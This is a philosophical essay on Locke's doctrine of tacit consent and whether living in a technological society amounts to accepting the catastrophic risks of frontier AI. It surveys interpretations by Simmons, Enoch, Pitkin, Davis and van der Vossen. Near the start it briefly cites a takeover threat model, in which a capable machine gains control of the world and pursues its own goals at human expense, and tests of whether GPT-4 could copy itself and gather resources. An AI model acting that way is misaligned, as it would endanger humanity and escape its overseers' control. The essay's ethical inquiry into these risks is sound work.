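# Locke's Tacit Consent and the Catastrophic Risks of a Technological Society

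## Consent, authority and the risk at issue

Tacit consent is agreement that a person gives by conduct instead of by words. The idea is famous largely because of the English philosopher John Locke, who argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that anyone who owns land in a government's territory, lodges there for a week or merely travels its roads has agreed to obey its laws. Most political philosophers now reject this claim, as Puryear (2019) acknowledges in *Consent by Residence* before defending a version of it. Outside philosophy, people still commonly reason that those who live in a place and take its benefits have accepted its terms. They may be tempted to extend that reasoning from governments to technology.

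Suppose a woman has never dealt with an AI company. She lives in a house with mains electricity, drives on public roads and goes to hospital when she is ill. She therefore belongs to a technological society, one whose members depend for ordinary life on large technical systems that few of them chose or control. She also lives with whatever danger comes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day and the work of building stronger ones. If she has agreed to that danger, she has no complaint when a company trains its next model. If she hasn't, the people who put her in danger wrong her unless they have some other justification.

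A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to a large part of humanity or all of it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns that people can probably build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, perhaps soon, and that such a machine may pursue its own goals at human expense unless its builders give it goals that fit with human ones. Häggström was writing in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, and stronger models have followed. Developers test for some of the abilities that would make the danger real. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, judged that it probably could not yet, called for further research, and released it. Häggström sees a precedent in 1945, when physicists on the Manhattan Project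 went ahead with the first nuclear test. Their own study had found that the test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but it had ended by recommending more work. People disagree about how large the AI risk is, but the question about consent arises for anyone who thinks it too large to ignore.

### What consent does

Häggström's paper opens with a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passenger, who has two close relatives in the car, whether to try jumping it. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone on board. The passenger declines. Häggström then lists how the driver differs from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One difference is that the driver asked, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few or perhaps none of his eight billion fellow humans for permission to risk their lives.

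It isn't obvious why asking should matter so much. The odds of a crash are the same whether or not the passenger nods.

The passenger's nod would change whether the driver wrongs him by trying. A surgeon's incision is treatment if the patient has agreed to it and an assault if she hasn't, and a stranger in the kitchen is a trespasser until the owner invites him in. Such cases are behind the title of Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). Dempsey, a legal philosopher, says more exactly that when consent is valid, the conduct no longer wrongs the person who consented. So if the taxi passenger had said yes, the driver might not have wronged him but might still have wronged the relatives beside him, or somebody on the deck of the ship.

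In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, A. John Simmons (1979) argues that consent, in the strict sense, is always to what somebody else will do. The person who consents gives the other party a right to act in an area where normally only she may act, and she takes on a duty not to interfere. A promise differs because the promiser's main purpose is to bind herself, and the other party's right is secondary. If the woman in the house consented to the AI risk in this sense, she would be doing more than tolerating it. She would be giving the developers a right to expose her to the danger, and she would owe it to them not to stand in their way.

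Consent is also limited to what a person has agreed to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to a routine operation has not agreed to an experimental procedure that the surgeon adds without telling her while she is under anaesthetic. Nor has she agreed to an act just because it would do her good. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and doctors who respect informed consent will let a competent adult refuse one even if she will die without it. So the argument that AI will probably leave the woman in the house better off, risk included, may be a good argument for building it, but it is not evidence that she consented.

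### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Express consent is agreement given in words or by an act whose recognised purpose is to agree, such as signing a surgical consent form, raising a hand in a vote or taking an oath. Because the purpose is recognised, nobody has to work out what the act meant.

Tacit consent is as real an agreement as express consent, but it is given through conduct that does not usually have agreeing as its purpose and that counts as agreeing because of the circumstances. Simmons gives the example of a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, says that attendance is compulsory, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. Silence usually means nothing in particular, but here the members have agreed to the change, and they are as bound to attend on Tuesday as if they had agreed aloud.

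Simmons reserves the word "tacit" for silence and inaction of this kind. Puryear thinks that is too narrow, because a positive act can also be tacit consent if agreeing is not its conventional purpose but it serves that purpose in its setting. The wider definition suits Locke better, since travelling down a road is an action. Miller, in *Consent*, uses the term more loosely still, reading Locke as requiring only acquiescence for tacit consent. On that reading, nearly everybody consents to nearly everything they don't resist, and the problem is then to explain why such thin acquiescence should make anybody lose a right.

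Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they have actually agreed. For example, an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and will die without a transfusion. She can't agree to it, but the doctors give it because they think she would agree if she were awake. Almost everyone thinks the doctors are right to do so. Enoch (2017) opens *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* with this case.

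Yet a patient who merely would have consented has done nothing. The patient who signed the form performed an act, and so did the board members, even if they just kept quiet when the chairman invited objections. To consent is to use a power that a person has over her own affairs, and a power has its normal effect only when its holder uses it. Enoch points out that treating hypothetical consent as a substitute would be odd, like giving a losing runner the medal because she would have won under other conditions.

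Enoch also raises a second objection. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to go on living and to see her family, those wishes already give the doctors their reason to act, and her imagined agreement adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to politics. If a rational citizen would accept the state because life without one is terrible, that fact justifies the state.

Not all philosophers conclude that hypothetical consent is worthless. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), also by Simmons, separates appeals to what real people would have accepted had they been able to from appeals to what fully rational people would accept, or to what real people could or would have accepted under pressure to answer. Only the first kind, which covers the unconscious patient, seems to him a genuine justification by consent. Enoch defends hypothetical consent by distinguishing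 two things that people want when they want to run their own lives. One is that their lives should not be alien to their deepest commitments, and hypothetical consent can be relevant to that. The other is having the final say, which he calls sovereignty and which requires actual consent.

This seems to rule out justifying the risks of AI, as a developer might, by saying that any sensible person would accept some risk for the sake of cures and cheap energy. That may be true, but the woman in the house is awake and has her own views, so she could be asked. If she is owed the final say, even an accurate guess at her answer doesn't give it to her. An argument in Locke's style has to rest on something she actually did.

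### Why Locke needs consent

Locke's own reason for insisting on actual agreement was that government can get its authority only from individuals who hand it over. He began with people living without government, in what he called the state of nature, where all are free and equal and nobody has a claim to anyone else's obedience. A natural moral law still applies there, and each person may enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that this law is too unspecific to run a society on and doesn't enforce itself, so people transfer the authority each of them already holds to a common government. This is why Locke says in section 95 that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent."

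One objection to Locke is that people are born under existing governments, not in a state of nature, and some of his opponents concluded that they are born subjects. Locke replied that a father can bind himself but not his son, who as an adult is as free as the father was. He gave the example of a child born in France to English parents. The child isn't the French king's subject, or the father would have no liberty to take him home, and isn't the English king's either, since he needs leave to be admitted to the privileges of an Englishman. Locke concluded from the practice of governments themselves that a child "is born a subject of no country or government". He thought people overlook this because each of them consents separately on coming of age, rather than together in an assembly.

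If Locke is right that a father's consent cannot bind his son, then earlier generations could not accept the dangers of industrial life on behalf of their descendants. This would undermine the argument that those generations chose industrial life and their descendants inherited the bargain, including its dangers.

Locke did not, however, require fresh consent to every decision. Illness and business keep people away from assemblies, their opinions and interests conflict, and a community that needed unanimity each time would not outlast the day it was formed. Each person instead consents to join the community and, by joining, to accept majority rule. A majority that is content with AI development can therefore bind the woman in the house only if she has already joined the community by some act of her own, and then only in matters she put under its control.

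Hardly anyone expressly consents to a government, and Simmons observes that most people have never been in a situation where doing so would even have been appropriate. If only express consent counted, almost no government would be legitimate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* calls clearly contrary to Locke's intention. Locke's solution was tacit consent, which he says in sections 119 to 122 that people give merely by using anything within a government's territory.

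### Authority, obedience and complaint

Even if the way out works and the woman in the house has tacitly consented to her government, we still need to ask what authority she has given it.

She may have granted political authority, which is a right to make laws for her and enforce them. She may also have taken on political obligation, which is a moral duty to obey those laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes this duty as independent of content. Where it holds, the fact that the law requires an act is itself a reason to do it, whatever the act's merits. A person who refrains from murder because murder is wrong is not thereby acting on a political obligation.

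Many theorists treat a state's right to rule and its subjects' duty to obey as the same relation seen from two sides. Simmons largely agrees in *Political Obligation and Authority*, where he suggests that a state with a right to coerce people but no claim to their obedience would stand to them much as a zookeeper stands to the animals. Others separate the two. Puryear holds that consent gives the state its authority while a promise creates the duty to obey, though he thinks continued residence normally counts as both consent and a promise.

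Neither of these is the same as giving up a complaint against being put at risk. Enoch gives a small example of how consent ends a complaint. An owner objects that someone has used her property, he points out that she said he could, and the matter is closed. Her complaint was against him, about that use, and she had given him permission for exactly that use.

Suppose a government licenses a chemical works upstream of a village, with a small chance each year of poisoning everyone there. A villager who has accepted the government's authority may not sabotage the works, and the police may arrest her if she does. It doesn't obviously follow that she has agreed to the risk of poisoning, or that the owners do her no wrong by imposing it. She can, without contradiction, pay her taxes and respect the licence while holding that the owners are risking her life without her permission.

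The owners can draw a reply from Locke. He says that a person who joins a community but keeps the right to reject each decision she dislikes has made no compact at all. So perhaps the villager, in accepting the authority of the law, accepted whatever risks the law goes on to permit. But Locke also wrote that the first rulers held their power only "for the public good and safety", which makes it doubtful that a grant of authority covers every danger a government might license. Moreover, the duty he derives from tacit consent is a duty to obey the laws. Anyone who uses his argument to defend an AI developer has to show why the villager, in having that duty, also loses her complaint against the developer, whether because the law permits the work or simply because she uses the roads and the electricity.

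## What Locke says residence and enjoyment signal

Whether the villager gives anything up by using the roads depends on what Locke thought such use signals. He explains this in sections 116 to 122, at the end of chapter 8 of the *Second Treatise of Government*. The explanation is hard to follow, which Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, blames on Locke's poor presentation. Russell rearranges the arguments before interpreting them, but they also make sense in Locke's order once it is clear what problem he was trying to solve.

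### The problem Locke faced

In his preface, Locke promised to "make good" the title of the new King William "in the consent of the people". Simmons (2000), in *"Denisons" and "Aliens"*, points out that this promise was awkward because few of William's subjects had declared any consent. Locke couldn't say that England's founders had consented for their descendants, since he held that a father's promise cannot bind his grown son.

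A father can, however, leave his land to his son on condition that the son joins the community, since Locke says in section 116 that the estate is the father's property, to settle as he pleases. The son is still free because he can turn the estate down. Locke adds in section 117 that commonwealths don't let anyone break off parts of their territory, so one heir after another ends up under the government his father lived under. But in Locke's view, each heir consents to that government by accepting the land.

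### From the estate to the highway

In section 119, Locke turns to people who have said nothing about their government. He thinks express consent needs no explaining. The hard part, in his view, is to say which conduct counts as tacit consent and how much it commits a person to.

Russell shows why Locke's first readers would have agreed that express consent raised little difficulty. Thomas Hobbes had already defined the express signs of a contract as "words spoken with understanding of what they signify". Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist whose main work Locke called the best book of its kind, listed speaking, writing and nodding as such signs. Pufendorf also allowed for tacit agreements, which others infer from the circumstances, but he wanted those circumstances to point to agreement on every side. He thought it would be very hard on people to hold them to an obligation on "any little hint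 or symptom of agreement".

Locke counts owning an estate, lodging for a week and "barely travelling freely on the highway" as tacit consent because each is an "enjoyment" of some part of a government's dominions. By "enjoyment" he means having the use of something, with or without pleasure. He adds that tacit consent in effect extends to "the very being of any one within the territories of that government".

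In section 120, Locke explains why anyone who uses a piece of land must submit to its government. The people who first formed the commonwealth united to secure and regulate their property, and it would be "a direct contradiction" to join for that purpose while keeping their own fields exempt. So each of them put his land under the government along with himself, and the land stays there for as long as the commonwealth lasts. Whoever later acquires any of it, by inheritance, purchase, permission or some other way, "must take it with the condition it is under". Van der Vossen, in *Locke on Territorial Rights* (2015), compares this, on the usual interpretation, to an easement. If a former owner gave the neighbours a right of way across a field, the buyer must honour it. The founders had good reason to accept such a rule, since course notes from Pomona College suggest that without it the state's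 territory would become full of gaps.

Locke limits the duty to submit in section 121. A government has direct jurisdiction only over the land, and it reaches the possessor "only as he dwells upon, and enjoys that". The duty therefore "begins and ends with the enjoyment". An owner who has given only tacit consent may sell the estate or give it away, and is then free to join another commonwealth or to start a new one with others in any empty place they can find.

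Locke also says that living somewhere for a long time doesn't make someone a member. In section 122, he compares a resident to a man who stays with another family for a while because it is convenient. The man has to follow the rules of the house while he is there, but he doesn't become permanently subject to its head. Similarly, foreigners may spend their whole lives under a government, enjoy its protection and have a duty "even in conscience" to obey it without becoming members of the commonwealth. Only "positive engagement, and express promise and compact" can make anyone a member.

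### A landowner, a lodger and a traveller

Suppose that in the 1690s a woman owns a farm beside the road to Dover. A Dutch merchant has taken a room in her house for a week, and a Danish pedlar is walking past on his way to the port. None of the three has sworn an oath to the English government. English law forbids anyone to export raw wool, and all three would make money by doing it.

The landowner signals consent by holding the farm, which Russell calls Locke's paradigm case of tacit consent. By holding it she acknowledges the government's jurisdiction over the farm, and over herself while she lives there. So she has to obey the wool law for as long as she keeps the farm, which may be forty years. She can end this duty by selling the farm and going abroad, but not by declaring the farm independent, because it stays under English law and any buyer takes it on the same terms.

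The merchant signals his consent by using the room. Locke says that every tacit consenter must obey the laws as fully as anyone else under the government, so a week's lodging creates as full a duty as a farm does. The merchant, like his landlady, may not smuggle wool. His duty differs from hers only in how long it is likely to last, since he will leave in a week.

The pedlar has only walked on the road. He benefits less from England than the other two and may never have thought about its government. Yet the wool law applies to him in full until he boards his ship, when it stops applying altogether.

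If tacit consent extends to anyone's mere presence in the territory, the merchant, the landowner and the traveller must all leave the country before they are free of its laws. When the merchant gives up his room, he steps out on to the highway and Locke counts him as a traveller, as he does the landowner once she sells. In section 121, however, Locke writes as if getting rid of the land were enough. In *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1991) credits David Hume with the doubt that most people who stay have really chosen to.

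If the landowner had a brother who had expressly consented by taking an oath of allegiance, Locke would consider him more tightly bound than she is after forty years of farming. Even if he sold everything he owned and settled in Holland, he would remain an English subject, "perpetually and indispensably obliged", unless some calamity dissolved the government or a public act cut him off from membership.

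Locke says little in these sections about why express consent should be permanent. Ruth Grant, whose interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks he had defence in mind. A society whose members could withdraw their consent when an enemy attacked would fail when they needed it most. On Grant's reading, people who enter society know this and accept the risk of dying in combat as part of the bargain. This is the closest these debates come to a Lockean agreement to run a mortal risk, but Grant derives it from the permanent decision to enter society, which the pedlar has not made. *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich 2014) follows Simmons in doubting that express consent has to be permanent. That doubt seems right, since the brother could have sworn to obey the laws of England for as long as he lived there, and Locke gives no persuasive argument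 that such an oath would be impossible.

How the landowner acquired the farm also matters. If she bought it, sections 120 and 121 apply, and she has consented only tacitly. If she inherited it, section 117 suggests that she first had to become a member of the society, which would require express consent, and she would lose the freedom to leave. It is hard to see why an heir should have less freedom to emigrate than a buyer. Russell calls the stricter rule a serious mistake. Locke was worried that heirs might take their land out of the commonwealth, and tacit consent is enough to stop them. Grant takes the stricter rule more seriously and suggests that Locke would ideally have wanted adults to consent expressly before they could inherit. Russell's solution fits the text better, because section 120 lists inheritance next to purchase without distinguishing between them.

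If Russell is right, an English-born person who has sworn nothing is in much the same position as a resident foreigner, who has to obey the law and may leave. There must have been many such people. John Dunn, a historian of political thought, suggests that Locke may have been thinking of the oaths of allegiance required of certain people, while Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, thinks that people gave express consent chiefly by seeking to vote. Neither suggestion would make everyone who lived in England a member, so Locke needs tacit consent for a large part of the population, not just for visitors.

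### Consent to a condition, or consent by presence

Interpreters disagree about why the pedlar's walk should count as consent. According to the usual explanation, which van der Vossen attributes above all to Simmons, the first owners each handed over a small part of their property rights when they formed the commonwealth, and those parts together make up the state's right to its territory. Simmons calls this right "a weak form of property". The government can therefore set conditions on the use of the land, and the pedlar accepts them when he steps onto the road, much as a visitor to a private park accepts the owner's rules by walking in.

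This land reading fits section 120 closely. It explains why the territory doesn't shrink whenever an owner dies or sells, and why Locke says in section 121 that the government reaches people through the land they use. It fits other parts of Locke's work less well. Van der Vossen points out that Locke thought the earliest governments grew out of families. Grown children kept obeying their father, by what Locke calls "a tacit, and scarce avoidable consent", and in time the father became a king. Locke doesn't mention anybody handing over land. The land reading would also leave England without jurisdiction over its coastal waters. Locke held that the ocean is common to all mankind, so nobody could have owned the water off Dover and submitted it to the state. This would have been a startling position while the English and the Dutch were quarrelling over fishing rights, and Locke never mentions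 it.

Van der Vossen's most serious objection draws on the *First Treatise*, where Locke attacks Robert Filmer's claim that God gave the whole earth to Adam and that political authority descends from Adam. Locke imagines a man who owns the entire world and refuses food to anyone who won't obey him. He argues that this man would not become their rightful sovereign, because nobody may use another person's need to force him into vassalage. Van der Vossen concludes that Locke cannot have thought that states get their authority by setting conditions on land.

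The objection is strong but not decisive. Locke says in the same passage that a compact might give the owner authority even though his property doesn't, and defenders of the land reading can answer that anyone who uses the land enters into such a compact. But on either reading, Locke's example would be hard to reconcile with the claim that whoever controls what people need to live may demand obedience in exchange for it.

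Van der Vossen argues instead that people consent by being present where a just government already rules. A government gains the right to rule an area by being the first to exercise power there justly, with the tacit consent of those who stay, and treaties with its neighbours settle the borders. The pedlar consents because he is in England, no matter who once owned the land under the road. This reading explains why Locke, at the end of section 119, extends tacit consent to anyone's "very being" in the territory, and how the foreigners of section 122 can consent even if they own nothing. It also places Locke with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who distinguished owning a place from governing it, rather than with Pufendorf, who based government over a place on ownership. Van der Vossen finds Locke siding with Grotius over Pufendorf in several other disputes.

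The presence reading is hard to square with what Locke says about land. Van der Vossen replies that in section 120 Locke is describing people who already live in a state's territory. They can't own land there and refuse the state's authority, and any theory of territory would agree. This explains section 120 fairly well. Section 121 is harder to explain, because Locke says there that the government has direct jurisdiction only over the land, which is odd if presence is all that matters.

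If being in England is enough for consent, it is also hard to say what the pedlar did that counts as consenting. On the land reading, he at least takes something that comes with a condition.

### Whether consent this broad does any work

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin made this complaint in 1965. In a passage that Klosko quotes, she says readers are likely to feel cheated and asks why we should go through the whole argument about a social contract "if it turns out in the end that everyone is automatically obligated". Consent was supposed to separate people who have a duty to obey from people who don't, but if farmers, lodgers and passing pedlars have all consented, everyone has that duty.

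Pitkin argued that consent matters far less to Locke than he makes it seem. Residents of a tyranny also walk its streets and inherit its land, but Locke doesn't think they owe the tyrant obedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that for Locke a government's legitimacy depends on whether it does what natural law requires. On this reading, his argument comes close to an appeal to hypothetical consent, since subjects owe a good government obedience whether or not they have done anything to consent.

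Simmons objects that Locke repeatedly says only a person's own consent can oblige him. He also answers the example of the tyranny. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a set of notes on his work, illustrates this answer with a promise to help a friend commit murder, which creates no obligation because the act is wrong. It doesn't follow that the decency of an act is what makes a promise to do it binding. Likewise, Locke could hold that consent to a bad government is void and still hold that consent is what gives a good government its claim to obedience. Simmons's answer seems to me logically correct, but it doesn't address Pitkin's complaint about the pedlar.

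Dunn argues that modern readers assume consent must be deliberate and voluntary, whereas for Locke it was enough that people were "not unwilling". Locke says, for example, that mankind consented to the use of money, though nobody deliberated about it. People took coins because others took them. If consenting means only going along with something willingly, the pedlar consents to English law as long as he walks through England without resentment.

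This is plausible as history, at least for the passages about money and early kings. But Locke also writes of freemen who give their consent "separately in their turns, as each comes to be of age", which sounds like a choice. Simmons adds that Dunn makes Locke consistent only by making him unconvincing. This matters more for anyone who wants to use Locke's argument today, because mere acquiescence still seems too weak a reason for anyone to lose a right.

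Simmons agrees with Locke that only actual consent creates a duty to obey, and he takes consent to be a "deliberate, voluntary alienating of rights". People can consent through their actions, but only knowingly, so a pedlar who doesn't know that walking counts as consent has not consented. Simmons also denies that people stay freely if the only way to withhold consent is to abandon their property and emigrate. He concludes that most people have no moral duty to obey their governments as such, a position known as philosophical anarchism. Locke would have strongly rejected this conclusion, and modern defenders of residence as a form of consent, such as Puryear, think Simmons's standard is too demanding.

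Layman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory*, doubts that anyone can reconcile all these passages. If consent has to be informed and voluntary, almost nobody has given it, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could oblige anybody. Layman finds Locke taking both positions. He prefers another idea that he sees in the text, that consent is part of joining in a shared activity and not a separate act beforehand. His example, borrowed from Hume, is two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. The idea suits a citizen who helps to run public affairs, but not the pedlar, who takes no part in them.

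Davis reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. A rebuttable presumption is something a court accepts as true until someone produces evidence against it. For instance, a court may presume that a properly addressed letter arrived, and the addressee may then show that it didn't. On this account, the pedlar's peaceable walk through Kent is not itself an agreement, but people who see it may presume that he has agreed to obey the law there, though they could turn out to be wrong.

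Some of Locke's wording supports Davis. Locke asks how far anyone "shall be looked on to have consented", which is a question about what others may conclude. Pufendorf, too, wrote of circumstances that "ground the presumption" of an agreement. Davis's proposal also partly answers Pitkin's complaint, because a person who can show that she never agreed does not count as having consented.

Other passages count against it. Locke says that the user of land "doth thereby give" tacit consent, not that he gives evidence of it, and the only way out he describes in section 121 is to give up the land. Locke is unlikely to have excused the pedlar if he had announced at the roadside that he accepted no duty to English law and then walked on. Davis admits that his version fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of the duty to obey the law, and he proposes weakening the tests.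 Still, Davis's version of tacit consent is probably the most defensible of these, because it claims the least. It also implies, as Locke's own wording does not, that if a resident has openly and sincerely refused, her neighbours can't cite her residence as proof that she agreed.

### What an extension would have to reproduce

Applying Locke's argument to something other than a government requires counterparts for several features of the pedlar's case. The pedlar consents to an identified government, which makes laws he can find out about and protects him while he is in its territory. His consent doesn't extend to a coachman who drives past him too fast. It also applies within a definite territory, England, and he can tell when he enters or leaves it.

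The pedlar takes on only a duty to obey the laws during his stay, and he can end that duty by boarding a ship. Locke needs this way out because without it the pedlar, who never took an oath, would be tied to England as permanently as the brother. The land reading also requires that somebody had the right to attach the condition.

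## Extending Locke's argument to a technological society

In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) thought that people in modern societies were in many ways already citizens of an imagined country called Technopolis. They depend on systems of transport, medicine, farming and communication that cross national borders, they respect the authority of those systems, and they help to run them. If Winner is right, the woman with the mains electricity is to Technopolis roughly what the pedlar was to England, because she uses its roads without ever having sworn an oath to it.

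Winner complained that people keep entering into social contracts with technology whose terms are "revealed only after the signing". Television is an example. Neither the engineers who perfected it nor most of the families who bought sets intended it to be a babysitter, but it became one, and by the 1980s surveys found that Americans watched for about seven hours a day. Winner thought people had real choices as a technology developed, and he was puzzled that they "so willingly sleepwalk" through the remaking of their own lives. A Lockean argument built on his account has to keep his idea of citizenship but drop the sleepwalking, because people who sleepwalk into an arrangement haven't agreed to it.

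### The argument in five steps

The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's having used an AI product. It goes as follows:

1. Living in a technological society, when one is free not to, is a sign of accepting its terms.
2. Drawing on its goods is a further sign.
3. Those terms include the catastrophic risks of frontier AI development.
4. A person has the power to accept such risks in this way.
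5. So residents have accepted them, and imposing them does not wrong those residents.

Steps 1 and 2 correspond to the two things Locke counted as tacit consent, being in a territory and using something in it. The word "sign" fits both readings of Locke. Living in a technological society might itself be the act of agreeing, as silence was for Simmons's board members, or it might only be evidence of an agreement, as Davis's reading suggests. If it is only evidence, step 5 would hold only for residents who had not openly refused.

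Because the first two steps aren't about AI products, the argument applies even to the woman in the house. But this makes step 3 harder to defend. Her hospital and electricity supply worked well before anyone built a large AI model, so it isn't clear why using them should have anything to do with AI.

The best answer is that she has accepted a general arrangement rather than any particular machine. Under this arrangement, people may invent and build things without first asking everyone who might be harmed, and everybody takes the bad results along with the good. Both her electricity and frontier AI come from this arrangement. A defender will say she can't live on its products for forty years and then reject it when it produces something she dislikes.

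Locke argues similarly about money in section 50 of the *Second Treatise*, where he says that people, by tacitly agreeing to use gold and silver, also agreed to "a disproportionate and unequal possession of the earth". People who took coins in payment were not choosing large estates, but Locke thinks that money makes such estates possible and that people who go on using it accept what it makes possible. This is probably the best precedent in Locke for step 3, since he treats using something as accepting its consequences for society as a whole. It is weaker than it looks, though, because people could see the large estates growing and still go on taking coins, whereas they cannot watch an AI catastrophe grow in that way before deciding whether to carry on.

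Residents also need some idea of the terms, which are hard to find. In most industries, an organisation that speaks of "risk acceptance" has used an explicit method to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds don't measure how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that nobody can know in advance the trade-offs involved in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. It concludes that even a public debate about these trade-offs would lack its usual starting point.

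I don't think this defeats step 3. People can accept a risk of unknown size if they know that its size is unknown, as the first volunteers to take an experimental drug do. The heads of AI companies have also been unusually frank about the risk. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against them, cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance of disaster at 25% and Elon Musk as putting it at 20%. Someone who follows the news in 2026 has been warned, unlike the first buyers of televisions.

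Step 4 is easy to overlook because it concerns what a person has the authority to consent to, not how she signals consent. A board member can agree to move a meeting by staying silent, but he can't agree to sell a colleague's house, however clear his silence is. Likewise, if a resident has no authority to accept the risk of a global catastrophe, it doesn't matter how plainly she signals acceptance.

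The conclusion in step 5 is also limited to whether AI development wrongs the residents who have accepted the risk. Developers could still be reckless, just as the taxi driver could be reckless with a willing passenger.

### The direct route and the legal route

Suppose the landlady on the Dover road keeps gunpowder in her cellar. She tells the Dutch merchant about it before he takes the room, and there are other houses nearby without gunpowder, but he stays because the bed is good. If he later complains that she put him in danger without his agreement, she can rightly reply that he agreed to the danger with the person who created it. His agreement would count even if no English law dealt with gunpowder. On the direct route, residents likewise accept the AI risk itself from the people who create it.

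Now suppose she tells him nothing, but the law allows every householder to store one barrel. The merchant has tacitly consented to English law by lodging in England. On the legal route, he has thereby accepted any danger the law lets householders create, including a barrel he has never heard of. In the case of AI, residents accept the law's authority, and the law permits developers to build the models.

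One advantage of the direct route is that it doesn't need Locke to be right about governments. A philosophical anarchist like Simmons, who thinks that hardly anyone has consented to the state, can still agree that the merchant accepted the gunpowder. But a defender of this route has to show that the residents' case is like the merchant's. The merchant knew about the barrel, could have slept somewhere safer, and by taking the room was answering the person who had told him about it. The woman in the house has had no such exchange with OpenAI, so a defender would have to explain why paying an electricity bill counts as a reply to the company.

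The legal route does not require showing that a resident knew about the risk, because people can be subject to laws they have never read. But it works only if Locke's original argument succeeds, the law permits frontier AI development in a strong enough sense, and that permission removes the residents' complaint against the developers.

It is doubtful whether the law has permitted this work in the relevant sense. A legislature may vote to license something, or it may just never forbid it. In the Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all, and their first answer is no. They want a democratic "greenlight" for the project as well as guardrails. A defender of the legal route can reply that people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and that the telephone didn't need Parliament's approval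 either. This is a fair reply about what developers may legally do, but it is less convincing about what residents have accepted, because a legislature that has never considered a risk has not decided to take it on their behalf.

The villager below the chemical works seemed to keep her complaint even though she accepted the law's authority. But in some matters the law does settle what people owe one another. If a driver keeps to a sensible speed limit on a clear day, other road users have no complaint about his speed, even if some of them would have liked a lower limit. So the legal route works only if the law's permission settles what developers and residents owe one another, as a speed limit does for drivers.

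Nineteenth-century judges disagreed about when owners should be liable for the dangers of industry. In a New York case, a steam boiler at a paper mill exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. LSD.law's *Losee v. Buchanan*, a study guide to the case, explains that the court would not make the owners pay unless they had been negligent. The court reasoned in 1873 that civilised life needs factories and railways, and that the neighbour is compensated by his share in the general good. A few years earlier, English judges had taken the opposite view in Rylands v Fletcher. They held that anyone who keeps on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", as quoted in an Oxford University Press podcast for law students.

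The New York court came very close to steps 2 and 3. But the contrast between the two cases is a problem for the direct route. A mill owner's neighbour in Lancashire could demand payment for damage that a neighbour in New York had to bear, though both rode on trains and bought factory cloth. The courts decided what each had to put up with, and living in an industrial society did not settle it. That fits the legal route better, although the judges were deciding who should pay after an accident, and the New York court did not say that the neighbour had agreed to the explosion.

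### Finding a government, a highway and a port

Each part of Locke's case needs a counterpart, and the two routes supply different ones.

| Locke's England | Direct route | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| The government, which receives the consent | AI developers, or everyone who takes part in a technological society | The government of the country where the resident lives |
| The territory | Wherever modern technical systems reach | That country |
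| The highway | Electricity, hospitals, roads and perhaps AI services | The same goods, as things used under that country's laws |
| The wool law | An unwritten rule that people may build new technology without asking everyone it endangers | Whatever the country's laws say about AI, including what they leave out |
| Boarding the ship | Giving up modern technology | Emigrating |

Locke's argument fits a technological society badly in places. Consent requires another party, who gains a right to act. If people consent through the law, that party is the state, but the risk from AI crosses state borders. A woman in Nairobi may have tacitly consented to the laws of Kenya without consenting to those of California, yet a company in California could put her in as much danger as the people living nearby.

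An AI company is a more natural recipient of consent on the direct route, since its customers expressly agree to its terms by clicking. According to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026), the usual terms offer the service "as is", disclaim warranties and cap what the company will pay. A customer who accepts them has agreed to limits on what she can claim if the chatbot gives her bad advice. Even those limits may not hold, and a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for what its chatbot had told a passenger. Such terms do not permit the company to endanger the customer's life by training a more powerful model, and people who have never been customers have not agreed even to the terms.

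The remaining possibility is that residents consent to no one in particular. Money is again a helpful example, because people who took coins were agreeing with one another, not with a king or a bank. Perhaps the residents of a technological society likewise give one another general permission to build risky things, and AI developers are among those who have it. This seems to me the most promising form of the direct route, because it explains how someone could accept a risk from a company she has never heard of. But such a general permission usually has limits that everyone understands. Drivers accept the risks of ordinary traffic from one another, but not the risk of a race through the town centre. A developer would have to show that frontier AI falls within similar limits.

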